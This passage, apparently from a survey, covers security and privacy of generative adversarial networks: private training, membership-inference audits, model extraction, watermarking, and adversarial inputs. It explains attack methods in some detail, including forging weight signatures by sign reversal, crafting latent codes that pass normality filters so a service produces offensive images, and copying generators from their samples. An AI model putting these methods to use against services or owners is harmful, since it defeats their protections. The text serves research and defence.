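Differential privacy gives real protection at an ε of 1 but guarantees almost none at an ε of 10. People may still be fairly safe in practice at an ε of 10, because the guarantee covers even the most exposed record and an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset, and most attackers know far less.

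The definition also applies to single records, so it gives weaker protection to a person who has several. If a patient has five hospital stays in the data, each stored as a separate record, the ratio for the patient is $e^{5\varepsilon}$, which is about 148 when ε is 1. To protect patients, a developer has to treat all of a patient's stays as one record.

### How to train a GAN privately

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the program takes a batch of records, calculates the gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) and makes a small step. DP-SGD calculates a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $b$ records in the batch, shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds random noise to the sum and takes the average:

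$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

With a limit of 1 and a batch of 200, no record can move the average by more than 1/200. If σ is also 1, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 1/200, which hides the record's contribution. An accounting method adds up the privacy loss from all the steps, and training stops when the total reaches the chosen ε.

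The noise can easily drown out the useful signal. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector has length √1,000,000 / 200 = 5, while the average of the shortened gradients has length at most 1. Increasing the batch size from 200 to 2,000 with the same σ would reduce the noise length to 0.5. The gain is smaller in practice, because each record then takes part in more steps and σ has to rise to compensate.

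In a GAN, only the discriminator needs DP-SGD, because the generator learns about the real data only through the discriminator. Anything computed from a differentially private result without using the data again has the same privacy guarantee, a rule known as post-processing. Generator updates therefore add no privacy loss, and the guarantee also covers every synthetic record the generator produces.

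DPGAN adds noise to the discriminator's updates. According to Sun and colleagues, it limits the gradients indirectly, by clipping the discriminator's weights. The trained discriminator is also differentially private, so an attacker who obtained it could learn no more about the training data from its scores than ε allows.

GS-WGAN trains the discriminator without noise and protects only the information passed to the generator. When the discriminator scores a synthetic image, the program calculates how each pixel should change to raise the score. GS-WGAN scales these numbers down and adds noise to them, and the generator learns from the result. A small image has far fewer pixels than the discriminator has weights, so the noise disturbs fewer numbers than it would if it were added for every weight. But the developer has to keep the discriminator secret, because it has learned from the real records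 with no protection.

PATE-GAN adds noise to votes. The developer divides the real data into separate parts and trains one discriminator, called a teacher, on each part. The teachers vote on whether each synthetic record is real or fake, and the program adds noise to the two totals before choosing the label with the higher total. Another discriminator, the student, learns only from synthetic records with these noisy labels, and the generator learns only from the student. Each person's record is in only one part, so it can change only one teacher's vote. If ten teachers split 8 to 2, removing the record could at most change the split to 7 to 3 or 9 to 1, and enough noise hides that difference.

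### Restoring the balance between the networks

Early private GANs produced poor samples. *Private GANs, Revisited* (Bie, Kamath and Zhang, 2023) attributes much of this problem to the noise added for privacy, which slows the discriminator's learning but not the generator's. If the two networks take turns training as usual, the discriminator falls behind and its feedback becomes useless to the generator.

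Bie and colleagues addressed this by updating the discriminator many times for each generator update. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee if the total number of discriminator updates stays the same. With 50,000 discriminator updates, a developer can make 50,000 generator updates at a ratio of one to one, or 1,000 at a ratio of 50 to one, each guided by a better-trained discriminator. Training failed entirely when the ratio was outside a certain range. They improved the results further with larger batches and with a rule that changes the ratio during training according to how well the discriminator recognises synthetic samples.

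Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) measured the privacy and quality of such GANs in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*. They trained GANs with a fixed ratio, GANs with the adaptive rule, and diffusion models on MNIST's handwritten digits, and set δ to $10^{-5}$. For each type of model, they trained 20 shadow models on separate data to prepare a membership attack.

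| Privacy level | Fixed-ratio GAN: AUC | FID | Adaptive GAN: AUC | FID | Diffusion: AUC | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.74 | 5.1 | n/a | n/a | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| ε = 10 | 0.53 | 39.7 | 0.51 | 18.6 | 0.60 | 14.1 |
| ε = 5 | 0.50 | 101.8 | 0.49 | 34.1 | 0.55 | 30.2 |
| ε = 1 | 0.49 | 183.2 | 0.48 | 73.2 | 0.52 | 72.9 |

Private training stopped the attack on the GANs almost completely, even at ε = 10, where the privacy guarantee allows a nearly perfect attack. However, image quality fell sharply. The fixed-ratio GAN's FID rose from 5.1 to 39.7 at ε = 10 and to 183.2 at ε = 1. The adaptive rule reduced this loss of quality by more than half at every level, with no sign of extra leakage, but an FID of 73.2 on small black-and-white digits is still poor.

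These AUCs could still hide a few exposed digits at ε = 10. At ε = 1, the guarantee covers those as well.

### Do private GANs leak less than private diffusion models?

Sebag and colleagues concluded that GANs have a structural advantage over diffusion models at the same ε. Their results at ε = 10 fit this claim, with an attack AUC of 0.51 or 0.53 for the GANs and 0.60 for the diffusion model. The adaptive GAN at ε = 10 also had a better FID and a lower AUC than the diffusion model at ε = 5. But the AUCs were almost equal without privacy protection, and at ε = 1 they differed by only 0.03 or 0.04. All the results come from one simple dataset, and Sebag and colleagues gave no error ranges for the attack scores.

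The attacks also differed. The attack on GANs used the discriminator's score, while the attack on diffusion models used the model's error in removing noise from a picture. The diffusion attack also compared how likely each error was for members and for non-members, a method that has proved strong elsewhere, so part of the gap could reflect a better attack on diffusion models. However, the attack on GANs needs the discriminator's scores, which a real attacker may not have.

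To explain the gap, Sebag and colleagues used a property called stability. A training procedure is β-stable if removing one record changes the loss at any point by at most β. For DP-SGD with $m$ records, $T$ steps and a step size α, they derived

$$\beta \le \frac{2LC\alpha T}{m}$$

where $L$ measures how quickly the loss changes with the weights. A given record is in the batch with probability $b/m$ and, when it is, moves the average by at most about $C/b$, so the expected effect per step is about $C/m$. They then proved that an attacker's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is at most a constant times β.

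The bound for diffusion models is larger because their loss gives extra weight to pictures with little noise. The weight is $(s^2 + s_0^2)/(s\,s_0)^2$, where $s$ is the amount of noise and $s_0$ is the spread of the data. With $s_0$ at 0.5, the weight rises from 8 to 404 as $s$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Sebag and colleagues also assumed that diffusion models train for more steps.

A higher upper limit on leakage does not show that diffusion models leak more, because their actual leakage could still be lower. The loss weights are also a doubtful explanation. DP-SGD caps the length of every record's gradient at the same limit, however large the weight is, and the attack uses the unweighted error, so a direct bound on that error would not contain the weights. The assumption about the number of steps cannot explain the experiment either, since Sebag and colleagues gave all the models the same training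 budget.

The derivation also has a gap, because it assumes that two versions of a model, one trained with the record and one without, make identical updates whenever the record is not in the batch. But once their weights differ, the two versions calculate different gradients even from the same batch, and in a neural network those differences can grow. The experiment is therefore better evidence for an advantage, but it needs repeating on other data with equally strong attacks.

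### When the code does not match the proof

PATE-GAN's guarantee holds only if each record is used to train only one teacher model, the noise is large enough and the program calculates the privacy loss correctly. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) checked six public implementations, three of them by some of PATE-GAN's inventors, and found 19 privacy violations, with at least one in each implementation.

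Two versions had one discriminator trained on all the data instead of teachers, and did not track the privacy loss. In a third, an indexing mistake gave every teacher the same part of the data. That version also set the noise scale to λ instead of 1/λ, so with the audit's λ of 0.001, the scale was 0.001 instead of 1,000. In the version from Synthcity, a popular library, every teacher was eventually trained on every record, and another indexing mistake made the reported ε too low. Four of the six versions also took each column's minimum and maximum from the real data without adding noise.

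Ganev and colleagues did not rely only on reading the code. They also ran an audit, which turns a membership attack into a test of the claimed ε. The auditor trains many generators with a chosen record and many without it, and counts how often an attack confuses the two groups. If $\bar{\alpha}$ and $\bar{\beta}$ are cautious upper estimates of the false positive and false negative rates, the true ε should be at least

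$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}} = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\bar{\alpha}-\delta}{\bar{\beta}},\ \ln\frac{1-\bar{\beta}-\delta}{\bar{\alpha}},\ 0\right\}$$

If both error rates are at most 5%, for example, ε must be at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, so a developer who claims an ε of 1 is wrong. An audit can disprove a claim but not confirm it, because a better attack might make fewer errors. The number of trials also limits how high a lower bound on ε an audit can establish. Here, even a perfect attack could have shown only that ε was at least about 4.7.

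The tests used 24,000 generators, each trained with a claimed ε of 1. Half of the tests used an artificial worst case, a dataset of four identical records and one very different one. The other half used real medical data and an unusual record from it. The attacker saw only synthetic data. In both cases, the measured ε was well above the claimed 1 for all six versions.

Coding mistakes may not explain all of this. Two versions, from Borealis AI and the SmartNoise library, divided the data correctly, and their accounting mistake overstated the privacy loss, which should make them stop training too early, but they still leaked a lot. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a difference between PATE-GAN's privacy analysis and that of PATE, the earlier classifier method it builds on. If so, correcting the code alone would not restore the guarantee.

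The audit also cast doubt on PATE-GAN's reported usefulness. On four datasets, none of the versions matched the original results for classifiers trained on the synthetic data. The inventors' first version came close only when Ganev and colleagues gave it the exact number of records in each class, which is information about the real data that the privacy accounting did not cover. On a credit-card fraud dataset, where 0.17% of the records are fraudulent, this raised the classifiers' average AUC from 0.50 to 0.88.

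Ganev and colleagues told the developers about the problems in June 2024, and by February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them. Synthcity and SmartNoise were each getting more than 4,500 downloads a month.

These mistakes affect other research. Ward and colleagues warned that differential privacy can fail in practice, because their attacks caught 19% of members with no false positives on the ten datasets where PATE-GAN with ε = 1 leaked most. They chose those ten after seeing the results, and some datasets had few non-members. An attack that flags none of 100 non-members could still have a true false positive rate of about 3%, and ε = 1 would then allow it to catch about 8% of members. Selection, luck and the code could each explain some of the remaining difference, since Ward and colleagues used Synthcity's version of PATE-GAN. The result is a good reason to distrust that version, but it is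 weak evidence against differential privacy itself.

### Learning about a population or about one person

Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi claimed in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (December 2025) that synthetic data leak training-set membership even when the generator is differentially private. Their attacker draws many synthetic records, groups similar ones into clusters and takes the most central record of each cluster. They count the attack as successful when that record lies within a chosen distance of any real record.

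This measure cannot show whether a person's record was in the training set, because Mustaquim and colleagues trained every generator on the full dataset and compared the output with the same data, leaving no non-members to compare. A good generator produces many records of typical people, such as married office workers of about 40, and these records are as close to real people outside the training set as to those in it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (2025) similarly argues that distance measures in general may reveal little about leakage unless they treat training records and held-out records separately.

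The reported numbers are also inconsistent. According to the text, fewer than 10% of the central records from the two private generators, PATE-GAN and PrivBayes, were within 0.1 of a real record on the Adult and bank datasets. But in a table in the same paper, 90% of PrivBayes's central records on Adult are within 0.0518. On that dataset, PrivBayes had a median distance to the real data of 0.0137, compared with 0.0171 for CTGAN, which has no privacy protection. If closeness meant leakage, PrivBayes would leak more than CTGAN. A simpler explanation is that PrivBayes learned the common types of people well.

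Differential privacy is meant to let a generator reproduce a large cluster of records without revealing whether any one person took part. Removing one person from the 48,842 in the Adult dataset barely moves the centre of such a cluster. To test for a real leak, Mustaquim and colleagues could have trained the generator on half of the records and checked whether the central records lay closer to that half than to the other.

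Differential privacy does not protect people from harm caused by what a generator reveals about a population. If synthetic data show that nearly everyone with a certain job and age has a certain illness, an insurer can infer that an applicant with that job and age probably has it, even if the applicant was never in the dataset. Differential privacy also does not protect against property inference on a large training set.

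## Can a GAN be copied from its outputs, and can the owner prove it?

Privacy defences protect the people in the training data but not the owner's investment in the model, because a thief can train a copy on the generator's ordinary output. Someone copying a classifier has to find their own pictures and gets only labels from the victim model, whereas a generator supplies the training pictures. If the thief uses them instead of the real data in the GAN objective, training pushes the copy towards the victim's output distribution, including the victim's mistakes.

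### Accuracy and fidelity

Hu and Pang (2021), in *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, measure a copy in two ways:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{FID}(p_{\text{copy}}, p_{\text{victim}}) \qquad \text{fidelity} = \text{FID}(p_{\text{copy}}, p_{\text{data}})$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the real images that the victim learned from. Accuracy and fidelity are both distances, so lower is better. Fidelity has a different meaning in work on classifiers, where high fidelity means reproducing the victim's answers, including its errors. A thief who wants to offer the same product needs good accuracy, while one who wants the data behind the model needs good fidelity. A perfect copy would have an accuracy of zero and a fidelity equal to the victim's own FID.

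The victim models were PGGANs and SNGANs trained on either 202,599 celebrity faces or 126,277 photographs of churches, all at 64 by 64 pixels. The attacker, who knew nothing about the victim's design, collected 50,000 of its outputs and trained a PGGAN or an SNGAN on them.

| Victim | Copy | Data | Victim's FID | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | PGGAN | Faces | 3.40 | 1.02 | 4.93 |
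| PGGAN | SNGAN | Faces | 3.40 | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| SNGAN | PGGAN | Faces | 7.60 | 1.39 | 9.57 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | Faces | 7.60 | 5.34 | 17.32 |
| PGGAN | PGGAN | Churches | 5.88 | 1.68 | 8.28 |
| PGGAN | SNGAN | Churches | 5.88 | 6.11 | 14.05 |
| SNGAN | PGGAN | Churches | 12.72 | 2.21 | 14.56 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | Churches | 12.72 | 8.76 | 30.04 |

The best copy came very close to its victim with a quarter as many training images, but every copy was further from the real data than its victim. To see why, Hu and Pang sorted the faces into 30 groups by content. The victim produced too many faces from the largest groups and too few from the smallest, and the copies exaggerated both errors.

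More samples helped, but with diminishing returns. When the thief went from 50,000 samples to 90,000, the fidelity of the PGGAN copy improved only from 4.93 to 4.44. The SNGAN copy of the same victim improved from 9.29 to 7.38, slightly better than the 7.60 that SNGAN achieved with all the real photographs. Hu and Pang give no error ranges, so this difference may be due to chance. Still, 90,000 pictures from a better GAN were about as useful to SNGAN as twice as many real ones. Hu and Pang suggest that a generator is easier to learn than the real world.

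The thief didn't need to know how the victim drew its latent codes either. Drawing them uniformly between −1 and 1 gave an accuracy of 0.98, compared with 1.02 when they were drawn from the normal distribution used in training.

### Getting closer to the real data

Some thieves may also have part of the victim's training set. Hu and Pang trained copies on 50,000 generated samples and then added real faces. Adding 10% of the real data brought the total to about 70,000 images and gave the PGGAN copy a fidelity of 4.54, against 4.65 for 70,000 generated samples. With 20%, it was 4.15, against 4.44 for about the same number of generated samples. With 30%, it was 3.78, close to the victim's own 3.40. Hu and Pang didn't compare the copies with a GAN trained on the real images alone, so we can't tell how much of this quality came from the theft.

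A thief who obtains the discriminator can also use it to choose the best samples. Rearranging the formula for the ideal discriminator gives

$$r(x) = \frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

So the score shows which pictures the generator makes too rarely. The Metropolis-Hastings method uses these ratios to correct the sample. The thief starts with one picture $x$, draws another, $x'$, from the generator and switches to it with probability $\min(1, r(x')/r(x))$. If the current picture scores 0.8 and the new one 0.5, their ratios are 4 and 1, so the thief switches with probability 1/4. After a fixed number of draws, the thief keeps the current picture and starts again. Real discriminators are not ideal, so Hu and Pang first adjusted the scores using 10% of the real data.

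They report that combining this attack with real training images generally gave better fidelity than using real images without selection. Their comparison of the 30 groups, which uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, gave mixed results. This divergence is zero when two sets have the same share of images in every group. For PGGAN copies of PGGAN, using the discriminator as well as real data lowered the divergence from the real images from 0.0082 to 0.0075 for faces, but raised it from 0.0170 to 0.0187 for churches. Each selected picture also takes many queries, so a limit on queries would hinder this thief the most.

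### Reusing a stolen model

A copy of a bedroom generator makes only bedrooms, but a thief can use it as a starting point for something else. Hu and Pang drew 50,000 samples from a StyleGAN trained on more than 3 million bedroom photographs and trained a PGGAN on them. The copy had an accuracy of 4.12 and a fidelity of 6.97, against the victim's FID of 2.65. They then continued training it on other rooms:

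| New data | FID from scratch | FID from the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 kitchens | 8.83 | 7.59 |
| About 168,000 classrooms | 20.34 | 16.47 |

Starting from the stolen copy clearly worked better than training from scratch. But almost any GAN already trained on interiors might have helped as much, and the thief could have trained one on public photographs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that theft works better than the legal alternatives.

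Image-to-image GANs give an attacker even more information, because each query yields a matched pair of input and output. In *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal*, Szyller (2021) copied models that turn selfies into anime, turn Monet paintings into photographs, or enlarge images. The attacker needed only to query the victim model with pictures of the same general kind as its training data. Szyller also reported that existing defences against copying classifiers, including watermarks, do not extend to these models.

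### Making the samples less useful

Hu and Pang considered a query limit the only real defence against a thief who wants accuracy. With 10,000 samples, the SNGAN copy of the face generator scored above 10 on both measures. Most people who want a few portraits would not notice such a limit, but a thief can get around it by pooling samples from several accounts, and it does nothing once the owner has published a large file of samples.

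The owner can lower a copy's fidelity by returning images that misrepresent the generator's distribution. In one version, the service takes two of the latent codes that a user requested and returns nine images from points on the line between them. These images resemble each other, and their codes are unusually short. If $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal codes, each number in $(1-t)a + tb$ has variance $(1-t)^2 + t^2$, which falls to 1/2 at the midpoint. A typical code of 512 numbers has length √512, or about 22.6, while a midpoint code has length of about 16, and the generator saw almost no codes that short in training.

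Another version returns variations on one face, changing features such as age, smile or glasses. Hu and Pang also tried altering the finished images with random noise, a slight blur, JPEG compression, or small changes that make a classifier label them as goldfish.

All these defences made the copies of the face generator worse. Random noise and the variations on one face kept working as the number of queries grew, while the other defences became less effective. Hu and Pang acknowledged that a thief might remove the noise, but did not test this.

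They also did not measure the loss to honest users. Someone who wants a single portrait loses little from a slight blur, but a researcher who wants 50,000 faces to train another system loses as much as the thief does, because both need a varied and representative sample. The owner cannot spoil that sample only for the thief without knowing who is asking.

### A secret input and a signature in the weights

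An owner who cannot prevent copying might at least be able to prove it with a watermark. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021) put two marks in the same generator: a logo that appears only for a secret input and a signature in the weights.

The logo works like a backdoor that the owner installs on purpose. In the version for DCGAN, the owner takes an ordinary latent code of 128 numbers and sets five of them, at secret positions, to −10. The generator should respond with its usual image plus a logo in the corner, so the owner adds a penalty to the training loss:

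$$\mathcal{L}_w = 1 - \text{SSIM}(G(z_{\text{trigger}}), y_{\text{logo}})$$

SSIM (structural similarity) compares two images and equals 1 when they are identical, and $y_{\text{logo}}$ is the usual image with the logo pasted on. Ordinary sampling practically never produces these five numbers or BAAAN's value of −100.

To test a suspected service, the owner sends the trigger and looks for the logo. This works only if the service accepts latent codes from users, so a thief can block the test by drawing the codes privately. *What can Discriminator do?* (2023) addresses this case by using the owner's discriminator to recognise the generator's ordinary output. In image-to-image GANs, the trigger is a patch of noise pasted into the input picture, which is harder for a thief to refuse.

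The signature uses the generator's normalisation layers, which rescale the signal in each channel by a learned factor γ. The owner assigns each channel a sign $b_i$ of +1 or −1 and adds another penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \sum_i \max(\gamma_0 - \gamma_i b_i,\ 0)$$

The penalty is zero only when every factor has its assigned sign and is at least $\gamma_0$ in size. The signs can encode text, with plus for 1 and minus for 0. The letter E is 01000101 in ASCII, so its signs are − + − − − + − +. The DCGAN has 448 channels, enough for 56 letters.

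Reading the signature requires the weights, so Ong and colleagues imagined a two-step process in which the logo gives grounds for suspicion and a court then orders access to the model. Adding both marks hardly changed the DCGAN's FID on small photographs (26.27, compared with 26.54 without them) but lengthened training by about a quarter.

### Removing or forging the marks

Ong and colleagues tested a thief who has the weights and fine-tunes the generator without the two penalties, and a thief who overwrites the watermark by training a new one into the generator. The table gives the average SSIM of the logo. They considered the logo unmistakable when its SSIM was above 0.75.

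| Generator | Before | After fine-tuning | After overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN (small photographs) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| SRGAN (enlarges images) | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| CycleGAN (street plans to photographs) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Fine-tuning did not remove the logo, but overwriting did. Overwriting clearly reduced the DCGAN's quality, raising its FID to 35.68, but barely affected CycleGAN, whose share of correct pixels fell from 0.58 to 0.57. The signature survived both attacks without errors, although the description of the overwriting test mentions only a new watermark, not an attempt to install new signs.

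They did not report testing the logo against pruning. When Rawat and colleagues pruned four backdoored generators, the hidden image survived only in BAAAN, so pruning might or might not remove the logo. Fei, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs*, did report that their watermark resists pruning, but theirs is an invisible mark in every generated image.

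In an ambiguity attack, a thief claims to be the real owner by presenting a forged watermark, without needing to remove the original. Ong and colleagues demonstrated this on an earlier scheme by Uchida and colleagues, in which the owner multiplies some of the weights by a secret matrix and reads a message from the signs of the results. The thief leaves the weights unchanged and looks for another matrix that gives a different message. This is easy because the thief can choose each row of the matrix freely. A row that copies the weights gives a positive result, and the same row with its signs reversed gives a negative one. In the test, both the genuine and the forged message were read without errors.

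That forgery makes the thief's message appear to be in the owner's original file too, so comparing the two files cannot settle the dispute. But a dated record of the genuine matrix, deposited before the model's release, could settle it.

Ong and colleagues argued that their signature resists forgery because changing it ruins the generator. When they reversed 10% of the signs at random, the DCGAN's FID rose from 26 to 91. But they changed only the scaling factors, and a thief with the weights can compensate for the change. A normalisation layer computes

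$$\gamma\,\frac{y - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $y$ is the output of the filter before it, μ and σ are that output's mean and standard deviation, and β is a learned offset. If the thief reverses the sign of every weight in the filter, $y$ and μ change sign while σ stays the same. Reversing γ as well then cancels the change exactly. The thief can rewrite all 448 signs this way, and even spell out their own name, without altering any image. An owner who kept the original weights could still show that the two files match apart from these reversals, but then the evidence would be the matching weights, and the signature would add nothing.

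### Do the marks survive when no weights change hands?

A thief who trains a copy on ordinary samples never sees the logo, because ordinary sampling never produces the trigger. The copy also has its own weights, which never contained the signature. The copy should therefore have neither mark, even if the thief doesn't know they exist.

Hu and Pang, in *Ownership Infringement Detection for Generative Adversarial Networks against Model Stealing* (2025), report that this happens. They found that copies made by extraction could not be identified by Ong and colleagues' watermark or by a method that hides a fingerprint in the training images so that the generator reproduces it. The second failure is more surprising, because that fingerprint should be present in the samples the thief collects. Fei and colleagues, by contrast, reported that their mark in the images survived in copies, so marking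 ordinary output may be necessary but is not always enough.

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) found the same weakness in trigger watermarks for classifiers, testing several families of classifier on four datasets. Copies trained from scratch on the original model's outputs performed the task well but responded to the triggers no better than chance.

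*Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to prove ownership of diffusion models without adding any mark. The owner keeps part of the training set secret and checks whether a suspect model reconstructs those images unusually well, much like a membership attack on thousands of records. For a model trained on small photographs, the AUC for single images was 0.982, and it stayed at 0.976 or above after fine-tuning or random changes to the weights. When the researchers trained a new model from scratch on 50,000 of the first model's samples, the AUC fell to 0.492. They had excluded such retraining from the thefts the method is meant to detect, although it requires the least access to the original model.

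*T2S* (2026) and *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) both report watermarks for classifiers that resist extraction. According to *T2S*, ordinary watermarks disappear because the network handles triggers with different units from those it uses for its main task, and a copy learns only the main task. A classifier watermark can rely on the victim model's answers to inputs that the thief chooses, but someone copying a noise-driven GAN may have only a file of samples. A GAN watermark therefore has to leave a trace in those samples to reach the copy.

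Hu and Pang's alternative, GAN-Guards, uses existing traces in a GAN's images. The owner extracts a copy of their own GAN and trains an independent GAN on separate data of the same kind. They then train a classifier to distinguish images made by the original and its copy from images made by the independent GAN, and apply it to samples from the suspicious model. The classifier might, for example, detect exaggerated groups like those in the 2021 experiments.

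This method needs no change to the GAN, and Hu and Pang report that it outperformed both older methods and remained effective when thieves knew part of how it worked. The harder problem is avoiding false accusations. The classifier learns what an honest model looks like from whichever independent GANs the owner trained, but a rival's honest GAN could have a different design or use some of the same public training data. A high score would justify a closer look at the rival's model, but would be weak evidence of theft without a measured error rate on such rivals.

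## Can altered inputs make a trained GAN fail?

Anyone who has a GAN's weights can search for inputs that make it fail, even if the training data were clean and nobody has tampered with the model. In a noise-driven GAN, the attacker searches for a latent code. In an image-to-image GAN, the attacker alters the input picture, often too slightly for people to notice. People can also protect themselves by altering their own photographs so that a face-editing GAN produces a visibly spoiled result.

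### Searching for a bad latent code

Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, made GANs produce pictures of things that were not in their training data. The attacker picks a target picture, such as a shoe, and looks for the latent code whose output comes closest to it:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \left[\, d(x_{\text{target}}, G(z)) + \rho(z) \,\right]$$

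Here $d$ is the mean squared difference between the two pictures' pixel values, and $\rho$ is a penalty that keeps the code looking ordinary. The attacker starts from a random code and improves it step by step, as in the search for backdoors described earlier.

Pasquini and colleagues trained DCGANs on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and ColorMNIST, which puts MNIST's digits on coloured backgrounds. Their 128 targets came from four other collections: handwritten characters, celebrity faces, shoes and everyday objects. All pictures were 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the average error for normally distributed codes of three lengths, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

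| Training data | 100 numbers | 256 numbers | 512 numbers | 512 numbers, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0106 | 0.0051 | 0.0037 | 0.0027 |
| House numbers | 0.0186 | 0.0114 | 0.0095 | 0.0053 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.0631 | 0.0529 | 0.0437 | 0.0259 |

At an error of 0.0037, a pixel value is typically off by √0.0037, or about 6% of the range, and the shoe or face is easy to recognise. At 0.0437, it is typically off by 21%, and the search failed to reproduce the targets.

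Longer codes helped the attacker by providing more numbers to adjust. A colour picture of this size has 3,072 values, which is about six for each number in a 512-number code and 31 for each number in a 100-number code. Pasquini and colleagues also found that the error was lower when the training pictures were more varied, but they compared only three training sets, which differ in other ways too.

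The same search also worked on ACGANs (conditional GANs) trained on CIFAR-10 or house numbers. The operator chose the class at random and the attacker could change only the latent code, but the search still succeeded for every target and class. The results were less exact. For CIFAR-10 with a latent code of 512 numbers, the error was 0.0091 instead of 0.0037.

A larger GAN trained on celebrity faces also produced pictures that were nothing like faces, including a handwritten digit. But some generators with a different design, ResNet, resisted the search even when trained on CIFAR-10. Pasquini and colleagues suspected the design was the reason, but gave no figures for these models.

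Unlike a backdoor, a bad latent code requires no change to the model, so comparing the weights with the published version would not reveal the attack. The attacker can get only what the generator can already produce, so the result approximates the target, whereas the backdoored generators described earlier reproduced their targets almost exactly.

The attack matters most for a web service that lets users supply latent codes. Pasquini and colleagues imagined an attacker who makes such a service produce pornographic or offensive pictures, which the service then stores and shows to other users. The attacker must already have a similar picture to use as the target, so the harm comes from the service appearing to have made the new one.

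The search needs white-box access, which is realistic when a service uses a public model or runs the generator in the user's browser. A copy made by model extraction would usually not be enough, because it learns to produce similar pictures overall but generates a different picture from the same code than the original does.

### Can a service filter out bad codes?

A service could test each code before using it, and the penalty $\rho$ is there to defeat such a test. It compares the code's moments, which are the averages of its numbers, their squares, their cubes and so on, with the values expected from the normal distribution:

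$$\rho(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i\,(m_i(z) - \mu_i)^2$$

Here $m_i(z)$ is the average of the $i$-th powers of the numbers in the code, $\mu_i$ is its expected value and $\omega_i$ is a weight. For a standard normal distribution, the first four expected values are 0, 1, 0 and 3. Pasquini and colleagues matched four moments for normal codes and six for codes drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

They then applied the Anderson-Darling test, which checks whether a list of numbers could plausibly have come from a given distribution, and 99–100% of the codes passed. This pass rate measures only how well the codes avoid the filter. The ColorMNIST codes also passed, although the pictures generated from them looked nothing like the targets.

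The attacker's codes passed the test more often than genuine ones would. Pasquini and colleagues set the test to reject 5% of genuine codes, so the chance that 128 genuine codes all pass is $0.95^{128}$, or about 0.14%. A service that received many codes from one user could treat a perfect record as suspicious. But the attacker could respond by mixing in random codes, and the service could not detect a single bad code this way.

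The test also ignores the order of the numbers in a code. Shuffling them changes the picture but not the test result, so a code can pass regardless of the picture it produces. Pasquini and colleagues noted that a stronger defender would check the finished picture. A service that samples its own codes avoids the problem, but then users cannot control the output through the code.

### Altering the picture that a model receives

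Users of an image-to-image GAN have to supply a picture, so the operator cannot remove this input. The attacker looks for a small change $\eta$ to the picture $x$, called an adversarial perturbation, that changes the output as much as possible:

$$\max_{\eta}\; L\big(G(x+\eta),\, G(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

$L$ measures the distance between the two outputs, and $\lVert \eta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the limit ε keeps every such change small. An attacker who wants a particular output minimises the distance to that output instead.

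The usual method calculates whether each pixel value should go up or down to increase $L$, then moves all of them by the same small step. It repeats this, keeping the total change to each value within ε. If the step is 0.01 and ε is 0.05, a pixel value that moves in the same direction each time reaches its limit after five steps. These small changes can add up to a large effect because they all push the output the same way, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel out.

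Mohus and Li found that most attacks on autoencoders use altered inputs, which researchers call adversarial examples, while most attacks on GANs target privacy. In an early case, described in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attacked the VAE-GAN, which combines an autoencoder with a GAN. An encoder compresses a picture into a latent code, a generator rebuilds the picture from the code, and a discriminator helps to train them.

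In one imagined attack, two people save bandwidth by sending each other only the latent codes of pictures. An attacker puts an altered picture of a kitten on a web page, and one person sends it to the other. The picture looks normal to the sender, but the receiver's generator turns the code into a different picture, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's account.

Kos and colleagues tried three ways to choose the perturbation. In the first, they train a classifier on the latent codes and alter the picture until the classifier assigns it the attacker's chosen class. In the second, they alter the picture so that the rebuilt version matches a target picture. In the third, they match its latent code to the target's, which is about three times as fast as matching pictures because it does not run the generator at every step.

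Their results show why an attack on a generator needs to be tested on the generator's output. When they tried to turn handwritten digits into 4s with the classifier method, the classifier's answer was 4 every time, but none of the pictures the generator rebuilt counted as a 4. The attack had moved the code to a place where the classifier was wrong.

Matching latent codes worked better on digits than matching the rebuilt pictures directly, but success depended heavily on the pair of source and target digits. When the attack aimed for the average code of the target digit, it turned every 1 into a 0 but only 12% of 0s into 8s. On house numbers, about 85 of 100 rebuilt pictures were convincing zeros when the attack matched latent codes, compared with about 5 when it matched the pictures directly. On faces, matching the pictures worked better. The perturbations were sometimes visible, and two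 of 12 sampled altered house numbers already looked like zeros before they reached the model.

### The signals that CycleGAN hides from view

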